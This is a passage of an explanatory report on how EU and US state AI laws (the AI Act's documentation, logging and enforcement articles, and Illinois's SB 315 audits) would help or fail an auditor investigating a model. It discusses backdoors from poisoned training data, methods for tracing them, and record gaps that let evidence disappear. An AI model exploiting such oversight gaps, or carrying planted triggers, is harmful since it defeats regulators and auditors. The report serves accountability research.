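| Technical documentation of the model | General-purpose models | None in Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Public summary of training content | General-purpose models | None in Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Technical documentation of the system | High-risk systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
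| Event logs | High-risk systems | Six months | The same dates |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the dates for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model, and to give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents, including the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power used and the energy consumed. A developer could provide all of this without keeping any intermediate checkpoints from the training run.

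Article 53 requires developers to keep the documentation up to date but doesn't set a period for keeping old versions. However, developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep old versions for ten years.

The article also contains an exemption that can make audits harder. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and information on its use, don't have to produce the technical documentation unless the model poses *systemic risk*, a category for the most advanced models. Exempt developers can keep their training data secret, but they still have to publish the summary of training content.

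The rules for high-risk systems are more detailed. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires datasheets that describe the training data, where they came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them. It also requires test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The list doesn't include checkpoints, gradients, per-example losses or the order of the data. If the example run trained a high-risk system, a datasheet might record that the letters came from three hospitals and that the developer removed duplicates, but it wouldn't show which letters the program used in step 438.

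Developers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to RGPD's *Article 18 Documentation keeping*. During that time, a developer could keep the datasheet and no checkpoints without breaking these rules.

The EU AI Act requires event logs from the system in use. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists their typical contents as inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, they must be kept for a period suited to the system's purpose, generally at least six months. Six months may be too short for investigating poisoned data. If someone discovers a backdoor a year after it was first triggered, the input that triggered it may be gone.

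Some engineers read the logging rule more broadly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends linking these logs to experiment tracking, dataset versions and a training-run identifier, so that engineers can trace a problem back to the training data. A developer who followed this advice would have much of what an auditor needs. But it is guidance on how to comply, and Article 19 itself covers only logs that the system generates automatically.

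Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The template asks for the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the domains that supplied the most content. The summary might therefore show that a developer used a newspaper's website, but not whether the data included a particular document, such as a patient's letter.

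Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, add data protection to the rights that the summaries should support. A list of sources is at best a starting point for data protection, because personal data can appear on almost any website.

### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

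These powers go further than the documentation rules. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the required documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. That could include an execution log or a list of checkpoints if they were relevant to a suspected breach. If this information isn't enough, *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to do so.

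Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, access can include the weights, the machines that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, which removes one of the main drawbacks of working on a developer's systems. Experts must disclose their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months.

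This is far better access than the outside investigators of OpenAI's agents had. But a right to request a record is of little use if the developer has deleted it. Article 91 provides for fines if a developer supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but a developer that says it did not keep the checkpoints may be answering correctly and completely. The Commission could still examine the finished model but couldn't recover the gradients from the middle of the run.

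The Commission has sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says the requests cover security and copyright, so they don't appear to be a general survey of training records. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* notes that a request is not a public finding that a company broke the rules.

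### State laws in the United States

California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems of any size that are available to Californians and were released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of examples, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to name the model that generated it. An auditor would need that name to investigate a trait that spread from one model to another.

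Three other state laws apply to developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their definitions and thresholds as closely aligned. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, the example run takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 17 million times fewer than the threshold.

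Only a few models exceed the threshold today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 will by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to have an independent audit every year (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The auditor must have relevant experience and access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

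Which records count as necessary will probably depend on what the developer promises in its framework. If a developer promises to screen its training data for poisoning, an auditor has a good reason to ask for the data and the screening results. An auditor may have no grounds to ask for training records if the developer promises only to test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report has to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers may learn whether the auditor saw any training records. But because the retention rule applies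 to the report, a second auditor who doubts its findings three years later may have the first auditor's conclusions without the evidence for them.

More audit laws may follow. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license independent organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar scheme.

### Could an auditor answer the four questions?

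An auditor who wants to know why a model gave an output would get the most help from a high-risk system's event logs, which can identify the input, the answer and the model version. A datasheet might then suggest which dataset to look at first. But attribution methods also need the weights and the training examples, and methods that follow the course of training need checkpoints too. The required documents can therefore establish what happened in deployment, but not which training examples were responsible for the output.

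To trace poisoned data with Shan and colleagues' method, an investigator needs the whole training set, the failed model and the input it failed on. The law requires only the input to be kept, and only for some systems, sometimes for just six months. Descriptions of the data's sources could help an investigator decide which supplier to question after a trace, but they can't replace the data, which privacy law may require the developer to erase.

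Auditors are in a slightly better position to check for leaked private data. If the Commission obtains access to the weights and a patient supplies a copy of their letter, the Commission's experts can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce it. They don't need any records from the training run. But none of these laws requires the developer to set aside similar letters for comparison. Nor can the experts establish an upper bound on leakage unless the developer trained with differential privacy and kept the ledger.

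The documents are weakest as evidence that the developer trained the model as claimed, because they contain only the developer's own account. A signature on a datasheet shows who is responsible if the datasheet is false, and the threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to be truthful. But an auditor can't repeat a training step from a datasheet. Without a sealed execution log, the data and at least the initial training state, the auditor has to trust the developer.
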